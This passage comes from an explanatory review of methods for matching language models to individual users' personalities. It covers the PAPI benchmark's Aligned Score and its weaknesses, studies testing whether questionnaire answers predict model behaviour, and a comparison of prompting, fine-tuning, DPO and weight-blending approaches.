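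To keep the evaluation manageable, Zhu and colleagues chose 300 test subjects from each collection with a method called k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with 300 provisional centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. From each group $S_k$, the researchers took the person $x$ closest to the centre $\mu_k$:

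$$\min_{x \in S_k} \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert_2$$

They released everyone else's answers as a development set, which other researchers can use to build and tune their methods.

### The Aligned Score

The Aligned Score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's. For a trait $d$, Zhu and colleagues first average the distances for each test subject $i$:

$$A_{d,i} = \frac{|m_1 - p_1| + |m_2 - p_2| + \dots + |m_n - p_n|}{n}$$

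Here $n$ is the number of test items for that trait, and $m_k$ and $p_k$ are the model's and the person's answers to item $k$, scored from 1 to 5. They then average the results over all $M$ test subjects:

$$\text{Aligned Score}_d = \frac{A_{d,1} + A_{d,2} + \dots + A_{d,M}}{M}$$

The score runs from 0, when the model gives exactly the person's answers, to 4, when their answers are always at opposite ends of the 1-to-5 scale. The preprint by Zhu and colleagues gave the maximum as 5, but the later version corrects this.

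Suppose an invented person and a model fitted to them answer four conscientiousness items, the last of which is reverse-scored.

| Item | Person's answer | Model's answer | Person's score | Model's score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks successfully | Very accurate | Moderately accurate | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Keep promises | Very accurate | Very accurate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Like to tidy up | Moderately inaccurate | Very accurate | 2 | 5 | 3 |
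| Jump into things without thinking (reversed) | Moderately inaccurate | Moderately accurate | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The distances add up to 6, so the Aligned Score is 6/4 = 1.5. The person and the model both average 4.0, so their trait scores would be the same even though one is a careful planner with a messy desk and the other is tidy but impulsive. The Aligned Score reflects this difference because it compares answers item by item.

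Reversing an item doesn't change the distance between the model's answer and the person's, as long as the researcher reverses both, since $|(6-a)-(6-b)| = |a-b|$. It affects only the trait averages.

The Aligned Score doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. A score of 1.0 could mean that every answer was one step off, or that three-quarters of the answers were perfect and the rest were at the wrong end of the scale. The second case could be worse for a user who doesn't know which subjects the model gets badly wrong.

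### What counts as a good score

A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without reference points. The ones below come from simple arithmetic, not from Zhu and colleagues.

Suppose first that a person uses the five options equally often. A model that answers at random will on average be 2 steps away when the person's answer is at either end of the scale, 1.4 steps away when it is next to an end, and 1.2 steps away when it is in the middle. The expected score is

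$$\frac{2 + 1.4 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 2}{5} = 1.6$$

A model that always chooses the middle option does better than random guessing, even though its answers contain no information about anyone. Its distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2.

Scores also depend on how the person uses the scale. If someone avoids both extremes and uses the three central options equally often, always choosing the middle scores 0.67 and random guessing scores 1.33. A score of 0.9 is therefore good for a person with strong opinions but poor for a moderate one. Researchers would need to calculate these baselines for the actual test subjects to know how much personalisation contributes to a given score.

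Zhu and colleagues report trait scores from 0.72 to 2.19 across methods, so some methods did worse than random guessing would for a person whose answers are spread evenly across the scale. A systematically biased model can do this badly. Developers train models to be modest and considerate, and a model that gives modest answers for everyone will be far from a narcissist's answers on most narcissism items, whereas random guesses will sometimes be right.

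It is also useful to compare a model fitted to one person with a randomly chosen stranger's answers. If the model matches the stranger almost as well as the person it was fitted to, most of its score comes from how people in general answer. The Aligned Score can't distinguish this general fit from a fit to the individual, which a personalised assistant needs.

### Items that appear on both sides of the test

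The preprint describes the 300-item questionnaire as a "superset" of the 120-item one. If all 300 items count in the test, the model has already received the correct answers to 40% of them and could copy them.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test, in which models write about each statement instead of choosing an option. According to their appendix, they left out the items shared with the short questionnaire. They describe no such exclusion for the main multiple-choice test, and in the preprint they define that test's items simply as the answers to the IPIP-NEO-300. They may still have removed the shared items without mentioning it.

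Zhu and colleagues write that their 307,313 participants completed both questionnaires, but that is also the exact size of one of the samples Johnson used to test the short version, and the archived data for that sample are answers to the 300-item form. It seems likely that each person answered 300 items once and that the "short" questionnaire is a selection from those answers. If so, copying a person's answer to a shared item always produces a match, because the person answered that item only once. Even the unshared items are easier to predict than what the person would say next month, because they were in the same mood when they gave the answers given to the model and the answers it predicts.

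The possible effect on the score is easy to calculate. If a model copies the shared answers perfectly and is on average $d$ steps off on the new ones, its overall score is

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times d = 0.6d$$

An overall score of 0.9 would then correspond to 1.5 on the new items, which is barely better than guessing when the person uses the whole scale.

If the test did include items whose answers were in the prompt, the results suggest that models did not always copy those answers. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 1.28 on agreeableness when Zhu and colleagues put the 120 known answers in its prompt. If it had copied perfectly, its distance on the new items would have to be 2.13, much worse than random guessing. It may still have copied some answers, and a larger model might copy more reliably. Copying would also bias comparisons between methods, because a model can look up an answer in its prompt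 more easily than it can recover one from a small change to its weights or activations.

The Dark Triad test doesn't have this problem, since its 18 known items and nine test items come from one questionnaire and don't overlap. But it has only three test items per trait, so a single answer at the wrong end of the scale raises a person's score on that trait by 1.33. This makes individual results noisy, even if the average over 300 people is fairly steady.

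### Who the test subjects are

About 60% of the people in the Big Five collection are women, and the average age is 25. About 77% are under 30, and 69% are from the United States. In the test set, 203 of the 300 people are women. All of them volunteered to answer hundreds of questions about themselves without payment, so they are probably more patient and more curious about their own personalities than most chatbot users.

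This skew affects the average that Zhu and colleagues report, which mostly describes how well a method works for young Americans. It would also be a serious problem for fitting if a system learned one set of preferences from everybody's data, but it matters less here because they fit a model to each test subject from that subject's own answers.

Their breakdown by group suggests that this matters. With their method, the match on conscientiousness was worse for people in their sixties, with a score of 1.29, than for people in their thirties, with 1.09. The match was also worse for women than for men on four of the five traits, even though women are the majority in the sample. The largest gap was in neuroticism, at 1.63 for women and 1.15 for men.

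In the same breakdown, the method's agreeableness scores were 1.33 for men and 1.53 for women, both worse than its main results of 0.94 and 0.98 for the two models tested. An overall average can't be better than the averages of both its groups, so the breakdown must involve different people or a different setup. Zhu and colleagues present the development set as a resource for studying such groups, which suggests different people. If so, the 300 chosen subjects are easier to match than the wider population.

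Selecting test subjects by clustering could make them easier to match. The centre of a cluster is an average of many people's answers, and averaging pulls extreme answers toward the middle. The person nearest the centre will therefore tend to give moderate answers that are typical of their group. People with unusual combinations of answers are less likely to be selected, but they may gain the most from a personalised model, because a model tuned to the typical person suits them worst.

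OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer about 20% of the questions, especially those that touched on self-awareness or consciousness. Zhu and colleagues excluded these from the analysis, so GPT-4o was scored on a different set of questions from the Llama models, which received a prompt format designed to make them always choose an option. If the refused questions were harder than average, GPT-4o's scores look better than they should.

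### The missing statistical comparison

Predicting some questionnaire answers from others is an old statistical problem that doesn't require a language model. Zhu and colleagues compare their method with several ways of prompting and training language models, but not with an ordinary statistical predictor.

The simplest such predictor would need no training and would use the person's average on the known items. If someone averages 4.2 on the 24 neuroticism items in the short questionnaire, it predicts 4 on every other neuroticism item, reversing the score where necessary.

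A better version would use the development set. For each new item $j$, a researcher could estimate

$$\hat{y}_j = b_{j0} + \sum_{k=1}^{120} b_{jk}x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the person's answer to known item $k$ and the weights $b_{jk}$ come from the roughly 307,000 people outside the test set. The weights would capture links between items that trait averages miss, such as a connection between keeping one's desk tidy and keeping one's promises. Because the Aligned Score uses absolute distances, the researcher would choose the weights that minimise absolute errors.

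With so much data and only 121 numbers to estimate for each item, this predictor would probably be hard to beat. It can't replace a personalised assistant, since it can't give anyone career advice, but the comparison is needed to judge how well a language model uses a person's answers. If the predictor scored 0.7 and the best language model scored 0.9, the language model would be failing to use information plainly available in the answers. If the language model did better, that would be good evidence that its general knowledge of people helps it to understand individuals.

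### Scoring written responses

People want an assistant that talks to them, so a match on multiple-choice items is useful mainly as a sign of how well the model will match the person in conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore also test open-ended writing. They give a model fitted to a particular person a statement such as "Would never cheat on my taxes" and ask it to invent a relevant situation and describe what it would do, think and feel. GPT-4o compares the result with the person's own answer to the statement and rates the match from 1 ("not aligned") to 6 ("perfectly aligned").

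The tax example shows that it is hard to score a single story against a neutral answer. The person had answered "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The model wrote about someone who is short of money, feels tempted to falsify a tax return, remembers a friend's painful audit and decides to report everything honestly. GPT-4o gave the story a 2 because it shows a strong commitment to honesty, whereas the person's answer was neutral. But a story about a tax return has to end with some decision, and a neutral answer could mean that the person cheats sometimes, has never thought about it or didn't want to say. One episode can't represent all of these. The temptation in the story arguably fits a neutral answer quite well.

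Three human raters did a similar assessment, without knowing which method had produced each text. They judged texts written for three of the test subjects and texts from models fitted to the raters' own questionnaire answers. People have an advantage in judging imitations of themselves because they know things about themselves that no questionnaire covers. However, the raters could see GPT-4o's ratings of 30 example cases during their training, so their judgments weren't fully independent of the automatic ones.

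Written responses are closer to how people use assistants, but they are still self-descriptions. For example, the model describes what it would do with a tax return without having to fill one in.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

If the only aim is to predict a person's questionnaire answers, a low Aligned Score is direct evidence of success. For any other aim, the model's questionnaire answers need to correspond to how it behaves, and researchers disagree about whether they do. According to *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), some studies find that models have stable and distinct questionnaire profiles. Others find that the tests are unreliable for models, that models' answers show different statistical patterns from people's, and that results change from one questionnaire to another.

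Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested the link directly. They first compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. By the standards of a personality questionnaire, the trained models had coherent personalities. Training made their answers more open and agreeable, less neurotic, and more consistent, with variability on the Big Five falling by about 40%. A separate questionnaire measured self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. After training, self-regulation correlated with the Big Five much as it does in people, with more conscientious and less neurotic answers accompanying higher self-regulation.

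Han and colleagues then gave twelve trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which each extra card could bring a gain or a larger loss.
- For social bias, the model paired names associated with different groups with positive or negative words.
- In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, half of which included invented names, and stated its confidence twice. This showed whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether it stayed consistent.
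- For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

Research on people predicts how traits should relate to these tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times with varying prompts and levels of randomness, and checked whether its questionnaire answers predicted its behaviour. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the answers did seem to have some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant associations went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% by chance, so the relation doesn't support interpreting the answers as human traits.

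Prompting models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores on the questionnaire, with an estimated effect of 3.95, but the effect on sycophancy was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. A developer who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the persona had worked.

For a personalised assistant, that second number is partly good news. A persona that is agreeable but doesn't give in to the user's opinion roughly fits the description of affective alignment without epistemic alignment. But the developer can't rely on this separation either, because they can't tell from the questionnaire which behaviours will change along with the answers.

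#### Objections to the behavioural test

Psychologists compare different people, some of whom are far more extraverted than others. In the repeated-runs part of the experiment, Han and colleagues instead analyzed each model separately, comparing runs in which its answers varied only because of the prompt and randomness. If a model's extraversion barely changes between runs, it can't predict much about its behavior. The trained models' greater consistency makes this problem worse. The objection applies less to the persona experiment, where the questionnaire answers changed a great deal.

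Larger models also seemed to do better. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and the largest Qwen model 82%, though only the last result was clearly better than chance. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may show a stronger link between answers and behaviour, so the experiment would be worth repeating. Until then, one clear success is a weak basis for trusting questionnaires.

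#### Stable answers that don't fit

Questionnaire answers can also become more reliable without becoming more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labeled by whether its author was high or low on each Big Five trait. They then tested the models with three wordings of the questionnaire instructions. Fine-tuning reduced the variability of the answers by 15% to 33%, which addresses a common complaint that small changes in wording can change a model's apparent personality.

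The models still didn't take on the intended personalities. Two levels for each of five traits give $2^5 = 32$ possible profiles. Rajput and colleagues tested all 32 and counted how many times a model's questionnaire scores were on the correct side for all five traits. Random guessing would get one profile right on average. The best models got three, and Google's Gemma 7B did so before any fine-tuning. A guesser with a 1 in 32 chance on each profile would get three or more right about 8% of the time, so one such result among dozens of tests is unremarkable.

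One of their examples shows how a mostly correct prediction can fail this test. A student wrote about a night out, wanting more fun, and parents who questioned every outing. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 predicted four traits correctly but wrongly labeled the student extraverted, apparently because it treated a wish for a social life as evidence of having one.

Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their success by reporting one trait at a time. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a method gets each of the five traits right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all five right with probability $p^5$. A method with 70% accuracy per trait would therefore match a person on all five traits only 17% of the time.

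Their standard is very strict, though. It treats someone slightly above average on extraversion as completely different from someone slightly below, and it counts a profile with one marginal error the same as one with every trait reversed. The Aligned Score handles this better because it measures how far off each answer is. But the eight trait scores that Zhu and colleagues report, and the total they calculate from them, don't show how often a model gets a whole person roughly right. Reporting the share of test subjects whose score stays below 1 on every trait would show this.

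### Imitating a real individual

A model built to answer as one person would is sometimes called a digital twin. PAPI tests digital twins within a single questionnaire. A broader test would build the twin from one source, such as a long interview, and compare its responses with the person's later answers and choices on other matters.

People change some of their answers when they take the same questionnaire twice, so it would be unreasonable for such a test to require a twin to match every answer. Rajput and colleagues cite studies of the IPIP-NEO in which the squared correlation between first and repeated results was 0.7 to 0.9, or correlations of about 0.84 to 0.95. These figures describe whole profiles, where changes on single items largely cancel out, so answers to individual items are bound to vary more.

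It is possible to estimate what Aligned Score people would get against themselves. If a person's answers have a standard deviation $s$ and their first and second answers have a correlation $\rho$, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Treating the differences as normally distributed, the average distance is

$$\mathbb{E}|X_1 - X_2| = 2s\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

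With $s = 1.2$, a correlation of 0.7 gives an average distance of 0.74, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.96. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, and real answers come in whole steps. Still, the results suggest that a score slightly under 1, which looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 4, could be about as close as people come to their own earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues don't report how consistent their subjects were, and couldn't have measured it if each person answered only once.

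Self-consistency is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit. When a person answers twice, chance variation affects both answers. A perfect twin would predict the person's usual answer, so chance would affect only the person's answer. Under the same assumptions, the twin's average distance would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 0.52 instead of 0.74.

Researchers can also divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency, but this can make a weak twin look strong. Suppose the anxious employee answers 100 multiple-choice questions about work and money, and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A twin that matches 60 of the original answers scores 60/80, or 75%. But if choosing the most popular answer to each question would have matched 50, the twin has gained only 10 of the 30 additional matches it needed to equal the employee's consistency, or 33%. None of the 100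 questions tests whether the twin can predict if the employee will take the new job.

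## Matching a person by prompts and by training

A developer who has someone's questionnaire answers can put them in the prompt or use them to guide further training. Prompting takes seconds and works on almost any model. Training needs access to the weights, suitable examples and computing time, so it is only worth doing if it achieves something that a good prompt can't.

### Turning a profile into a prompt

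Suppose the anxious employee answers four items. They mark "Worry about things" as very accurate and "Make friends easily" as moderately inaccurate, and choose the neutral option for "Dislike yourself" and "Avoid contacts with others". Worrying and self-dislike count toward neuroticism, so that score is (5 + 3)/2 = 4.0. Making friends counts toward extraversion and avoiding people counts against it, so that score is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. A developer could give the model this profile in any of three forms.

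| Kind of prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Pasted answers | Worry about things: Very Accurate; Dislike yourself: Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate; Make friends easily: Moderately Inaccurate; Avoid contacts with others: Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate |
| Character description | You worry a lot and have mixed feelings about yourself. You are slow to make friends, though you don't shun company. |
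| Graded adjectives | I'm tense, nervous, anxious, angry, irritable, depressed, self-conscious, impulsive, discontented and emotionally unstable. I'm a bit silent, a bit introverted, a bit unassertive, a bit timid, a bit unadventurous, a bit inactive and a bit unenergetic. |

Pasting a person's answers into the prompt keeps all of them, including the neutral ones. Zhu and colleagues do this with all the known answers in each PAPI task. The model then has to work out what those answers imply about a new question.

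#### Character descriptions

Jiang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, developed Personality Prompt, a method for writing character descriptions. They start with an instruction that names one trait, such as telling the model it is an extraverted person. Next they replace the trait's name with words that psychologists associate with it, such as "outgoing" and "talkative". Finally they ask the model to write a few sentences about someone with those qualities, and they put this description before the question.

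They tested the recipe on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The portrait raised its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 3.75, while the plain instruction to be neurotic lowered it to 2.83. For conscientiousness and extraversion, the plain instruction worked about as well as the portrait. The portraits also had unintended effects on other traits. Describing an extravert raised the model's conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and halved its neuroticism to 1.58, so a developer who wanted an outgoing but anxious character would have got a calm one.

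Jiang and colleagues also asked people to compare short essays by the prompted model with a neutral essay. Between 45% and 92% of the judgments matched the intended change, depending on the trait and the direction. Each figure comes from a single pair of texts, so they provide little evidence about how reliable the method is.

This recipe describes a single trait. To describe a whole person, Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rewrite all 120 answers as a smooth description without the words "accurate" or "inaccurate". Their published example shows that this rewriting can distort the answers. The person was neutral about worrying, but the model described them as someone who tends to worry. They were also neutral about trusting others, but the model described them as "generally trustworthy", which is a different quality. The description ends with their rich inner life, a trait almost anyone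 would be flattered to have.

The scores suggest that this loss matters. GPT-4o's Aligned Score (lower is better) averaged 0.88 over the Big Five with pasted answers and 1.54 with the portrait. Copying answers from the prompt could explain part of that gap, but not the larger gap on the Dark Triad (0.80 against 1.74), where the known and tested items don't overlap. GPT-4o evidently inferred things from the raw answers that it couldn't infer from the portrait. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored about 1.7 on the Dark Triad with either prompt, so it seems to have made little use of the extra detail.

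#### Graded adjectives

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes a character with 104 adjectives arranged in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative". Qualifiers set the strength, from level 1 ("extremely silent") to level 9 ("extremely talkative"). Level 4 is "a bit silent", level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative", and level 7 is "talkative" with no qualifier.

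A developer could convert a trait score $s$ between 1 and 5 into a level with

$$L = 2s - 1$$

The employee's neuroticism of 4.0 becomes level 7, and their extraversion of 2.5 becomes level 4. The resulting prompt, in the table above, shows the method's main weakness. The employee said only that they worry, but the prompt also includes "angry", "depressed" and "impulsive", because the adjectives cover the whole trait and the score doesn't show which part of it applies.

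Openness causes a more serious problem. Its adjective pairs include "unintelligent" and "intelligent", and "socially conservative" and "socially progressive". A user who scores low because they dislike poetry could therefore get a model instructed to be unintelligent and socially conservative. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked Google's Flan-PaLM 540B for extremely low openness, it wrote social media posts with conservative political views. A setting that seems to control only style also changes the model's positions, so it affects epistemic as well as affective alignment.

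The method gives control over questionnaire scores. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80 across the traits. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores rise in the right order, and the size of the change varied a lot between models. From the lowest to the highest requested level, the median score rose by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

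Setting all five traits together was harder than setting one. When Serapio-García and colleagues set only agreeableness, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's agreeableness score moved from 2.37 to 4.12. With all five set, it moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, though the largest Flan-PaLM and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, reports the same overall pattern, with more reliable and valid measurements in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

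### Training on examples of a trait

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on messages, each with a reply in the desired character. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers show the model a message $x$ with two replies, one to favour ($y^+$) and one to avoid ($y^-$), and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

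Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The bracket grows as training raises the probability of the favoured reply relative to the other. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original. DPO trains on the comparisons directly, so it needs no separate reward model.

Both methods need many examples of people with different personalities replying to the same message, and such collections are scarce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built an artificial one. They started from 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores, and fine-tuned one "expert" model per trait to write posts typical of high or low scorers. They then took 10,000 everyday scenarios from an existing set of dialogues and had a general model write the replies under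 the influence of an expert. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the researchers added the two models' scores:

$$z = z_{\text{general}} + \gamma z_{\text{expert}}$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives the expert more influence. Each of the 10,000 scenarios has two replies for each of five traits, which makes 100,000 short dialogues. In one scenario, someone suggests buying snacks. The high-openness reply welcomes the idea as extra fun, and the low-openness reply asks to stick to the plan.

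The trait labels on the posts may be unreliable. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the posts distinguished high scorers from low scorers about 94% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-4 in Peters and Matz's study, possibly because software had estimated the trait scores from text. If so, the dialogues reproduce the patterns that the software used to score people as open or neurotic, which may not match how such people write.

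#### Results against prompting

Li and colleagues compared the trained models with a model that was only prompted to show a high or low level of one trait. The trained models also received the trait and level in their instructions, so the comparison is between training plus a prompt and a prompt alone. On a 120-item questionnaire, the prompted Llama-3-70B averaged 4.9 for the high level and 1.4 for the low level, while both trained versions averaged 4.9 and 1.2. On a second questionnaire, training lowered the low scores by 0.2 to 0.3 and left the high scores at the maximum of 5.0. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were mixed.

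Supervised fine-tuning had a clearer advantage over prompting in preserving the model's mathematical ability. Without a personality, Llama-3-70B scored 59.8 on mathematics problems. A prompt for high neuroticism lowered this to 29.1, and one for low conscientiousness lowered it to 32.1. The fine-tuned versions scored 59.4 and 62.5, respectively. DPO did not share this advantage, and its high-neuroticism model scored 22.1. A nervous user whose assistant is prompted to match their personality might therefore get worse help with a mortgage calculation.

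Averaged across the reasoning tests, the fine-tuned model did better than the unmodified one at both levels of every trait, so most of the gain can't come from a particular personality. The extra training itself may have helped, for instance by making the model's answers easier to score.

### Personalized Soups

A separate model for every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical. Ten preferences with two settings each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Jang and colleagues avoid this with Personalized Soups. They train one model per setting, which takes only 20 models in this case, and blend the models' weights for each user:

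$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_n\theta_n, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

Each $\theta_i$ is the full list of weights in one trained model, and $w_i$ is that model's share of the blend. Their own test used preferences such as brevity instead of personality traits. Human judges preferred the blended model to a prompted one in 62.5% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 55%.

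Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to personality. They trained 19 models, with high and low versions for each Big Five trait and high, medium and low versions for each Dark Triad trait. They then used people's scores to set how much each model contributed.

Suppose a developer blends only neuroticism and extraversion for the anxious employee and gives each trait half of the total weight. A natural rule gives the high model a fraction $(s-1)/4$ of its trait's half, where $s$ is the employee's score on that trait, and gives the low model the rest. For neuroticism, $s = 4.0$ gives 0.75, and for extraversion, $s = 2.5$ gives 0.375.

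| Model | Share | Example weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.300 |
| Low neuroticism | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.050 |
| High extraversion | 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.0375 |
| Low extraversion | 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125 | 0.6 | 0.1875 |

The example weight is one of the billions of numbers in each model, and its values here are invented. It becomes 0.575 in the blended model, and the developer repeats the calculation for every other weight.

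Because the shares must add up to 1, adding traits shrinks each trait's share. Suppose training for high neuroticism moves a weight by $+\delta$ and training for low neuroticism moves it by $-\delta$. In the two-trait blend, the employee's neuroticism moves the weight by $(0.375 - 0.125)\delta = 0.25\delta$. With all five traits, each trait's share is a fifth, and the movement falls to $0.1\delta$. Even the maximum neuroticism score would move the weight by only $0.2\delta$. Under this rule, a blend is likely to come out milder than the person it represents, although behaviour doesn't change in strict proportion to the weights.

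### Learning from one person's few answers

Developers can also train a model on a single person's answers. Zhu and colleagues did this with DPO for each of their test subjects. If the person had answered "very accurate", the model learned to favour that answer over "very inaccurate". They had to leave out the neutral answers because they have no opposite.

Training a separate model on each person's answers did worse than pasting the answers into the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the individually trained models averaged 1.49 over the Big Five, against 1.19 for pasted answers. The gap was wider on the 70-billion-parameter version, at 1.44 against 1.04. Overfitting may be part of the reason. Training ran for 250 steps of 16 examples, or 4,000 in total, but each person had at most 120 usable answers. The model therefore saw every answer at least 33 times, which encourages it to memorise the answers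 instead of learning what they have in common.

Training on many people and then adapting to one worked better. Personalized Soups averaged 1.00 on the smaller Llama and 1.04 on the larger one. Zhu and colleagues also trained a shared model to respond to numerical trait levels in its prompt, which averaged 1.07 and 1.15. Both approaches learn what a trait looks like from a large group and need only a few numbers from the new user. Zhu and colleagues' own activation-based method did better still on both Llama models.

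On the Dark Triad test, each method has only 18 answers per person to work with. The individually trained Llama-3-8B averaged 1.84 and Personalized Soups 1.56, where lower is better. GPT-4o, given the same answers in its prompt, scored 0.80. Because GPT-4o is a much stronger model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it suggests that a developer with few answers per user may gain more from a better model than from more training.

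*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts language models to reflect mental health as well as personality. A system fitted to users in this way would have to hold much more private information about them.

### What each method costs per user

Pasting 120 answers in the format that Zhu and colleagues use takes 1,300 tokens, by a rough count. That is about a sixth of the 8,000 tokens that fit in Llama-3's context window, but 1% of GPT-4o's 128,000. A character description takes one extra request to write and then a few hundred tokens in each conversation, about as many as adjectives for all five traits.

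Individual training takes 250 steps per user, and the developer must also store and load a separate set of trained weights for each person. The 19 models behind Personalized Soups take 4,750 steps in total, after which adding a user requires only blending them. Soups therefore takes fewer training steps than individual training once there are more than 19 users. A model trained on BIG5-CHAT needs no further training for a new user, but it has only two settings per trait.

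### Moderate traits

Having only "high" and "low" settings for a trait suits few people, since most score near the middle. Suppose a user scores 3.4 on openness. Without any instruction, Llama-3-70B scored 3.6 on the longer questionnaire, which is 0.2 away. If a developer rounded this user up to "high" and used the fine-tuned model, it would score 4.9, which is 1.5 away, so personalisation would make the match much worse.

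Li and colleagues treat scores closer to 1 and 5 as better results, which is reasonable for showing that a method works but wrong for matching a person. A related criticism in *SAC* (2025) is that most existing methods can't control how strongly a model expresses a trait.

Graded adjectives address this directly, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores rose steadily through the intermediate levels. But they tested those levels on one trait at a time and used only the two extremes when they set all five traits together, so their results don't show whether a model can be slightly introverted, fairly conscientious and average in everything else. Pasted answers can describe such a person without any special wording. Personalized Soups can too, because the high and low models largely cancel each other out for someone in the middle.

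### Long conversations

A model may follow a profile well in its first reply but gradually return to its usual style, a problem known as persona drift. The employee's assistant might start by breaking the decision into small steps, but by the thirtieth message give the same long list of considerations it gives everyone.

One likely cause of drift is that the profile becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. A profile of 1,300 tokens is most of the text at the start of a chat. After 30 exchanges of 400 tokens each, it is less than 10%. Serapio-García and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse as their input grows and don't use all parts of a long input equally well. This is partly why they gave their models each questionnaire item separately. Drift can also reinforce itself, since the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation and serve as examples for the next one.

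Developers can repeat the profile every few messages, though this uses more tokens. Training avoids the problem of the profile shrinking relative to the conversation, because changed weights affect every word the model writes. But training doesn't guarantee a stable character. Each BIG5-CHAT dialogue contains only one message and one reply, so the dataset has no examples of someone staying in character through a long conversation. In the practical test by Serapio-García and colleagues, the model also wrote social media posts in response to single requests. These experiments therefore don't show how many messages a match lasts.

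A simple test would be to hold long conversations with a matched model, copy each conversation after 1, 10 and 50 messages, give every copy the same questionnaire items, and see how the Aligned Score changes. Researchers would need to separate drift toward the model's default from drift toward the user's actual traits. If a user is much bolder than their questionnaire answers suggested, an assistant that departs from the profile by becoming bolder is correcting an error.

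### Whether prompting is enough

The case for prompting is that the benefit of training shrinks quickly as models improve. On Llama-3-8B, Personalized Soups scored 1.00 over the Big Five, where lower is better, and pasting a person's answers into the prompt scored 1.19. On Llama-3-70B, both scored 1.04. In Li and colleagues' experiment with that larger model, training improved the average questionnaire scores by at most 0.3. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones follow long, detailed instructions much better, so the advantage of training over prompting has probably shrunk further.

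Critics of prompting reply that a high questionnaire score can come from a caricature. Li and colleagues argue that prompts produce only surface traits and sometimes exaggerate them. They also object that researchers often take the prompt's descriptions from the same questionnaires they later use as the test, so a model can score well by repeating what it has just read. Some descriptions, such as being the life of the party, also fit a language model poorly because they refer to social behavior it doesn't engage in.

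Their own scores don't show whether training reduces exaggeration, because their trained models were at least as extreme as the prompted ones. The relations between traits are better evidence that it does. Supervised fine-tuning reproduced the way traits rise and fall together in people better than prompting did. The mathematics results also support their claim, because people can be anxious and still good at arithmetic, so a model that loses half its marks when told to be neurotic is imitating a stereotype.

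The objection is strongest against prompts that give only a label or a list of adjectives, which is what Li and colleagues tested. If a prompt specifies only that a person is high in neuroticism, the model has to fill in the rest, and stereotypes are the easiest material. A hundred of the person's answers leave less room for stereotypes because they include details that don't fit, such as a worrier being calm with strangers. Researchers have not yet compared pasted answers with a trained model on mathematics or on the relations between traits, which would test the objection more fairly.

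All three prompts in the employee's example also tell the model to be the employee. That is appropriate for imitation, but an assistant meant to serve the employee needs to account for the anxiety without imitating it. A developer can get closer to this by changing the opening words from "You are" to "The user is", which takes no extra work and removes the instruction to act out the user's worries.

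## Matching a person by changing internal activations

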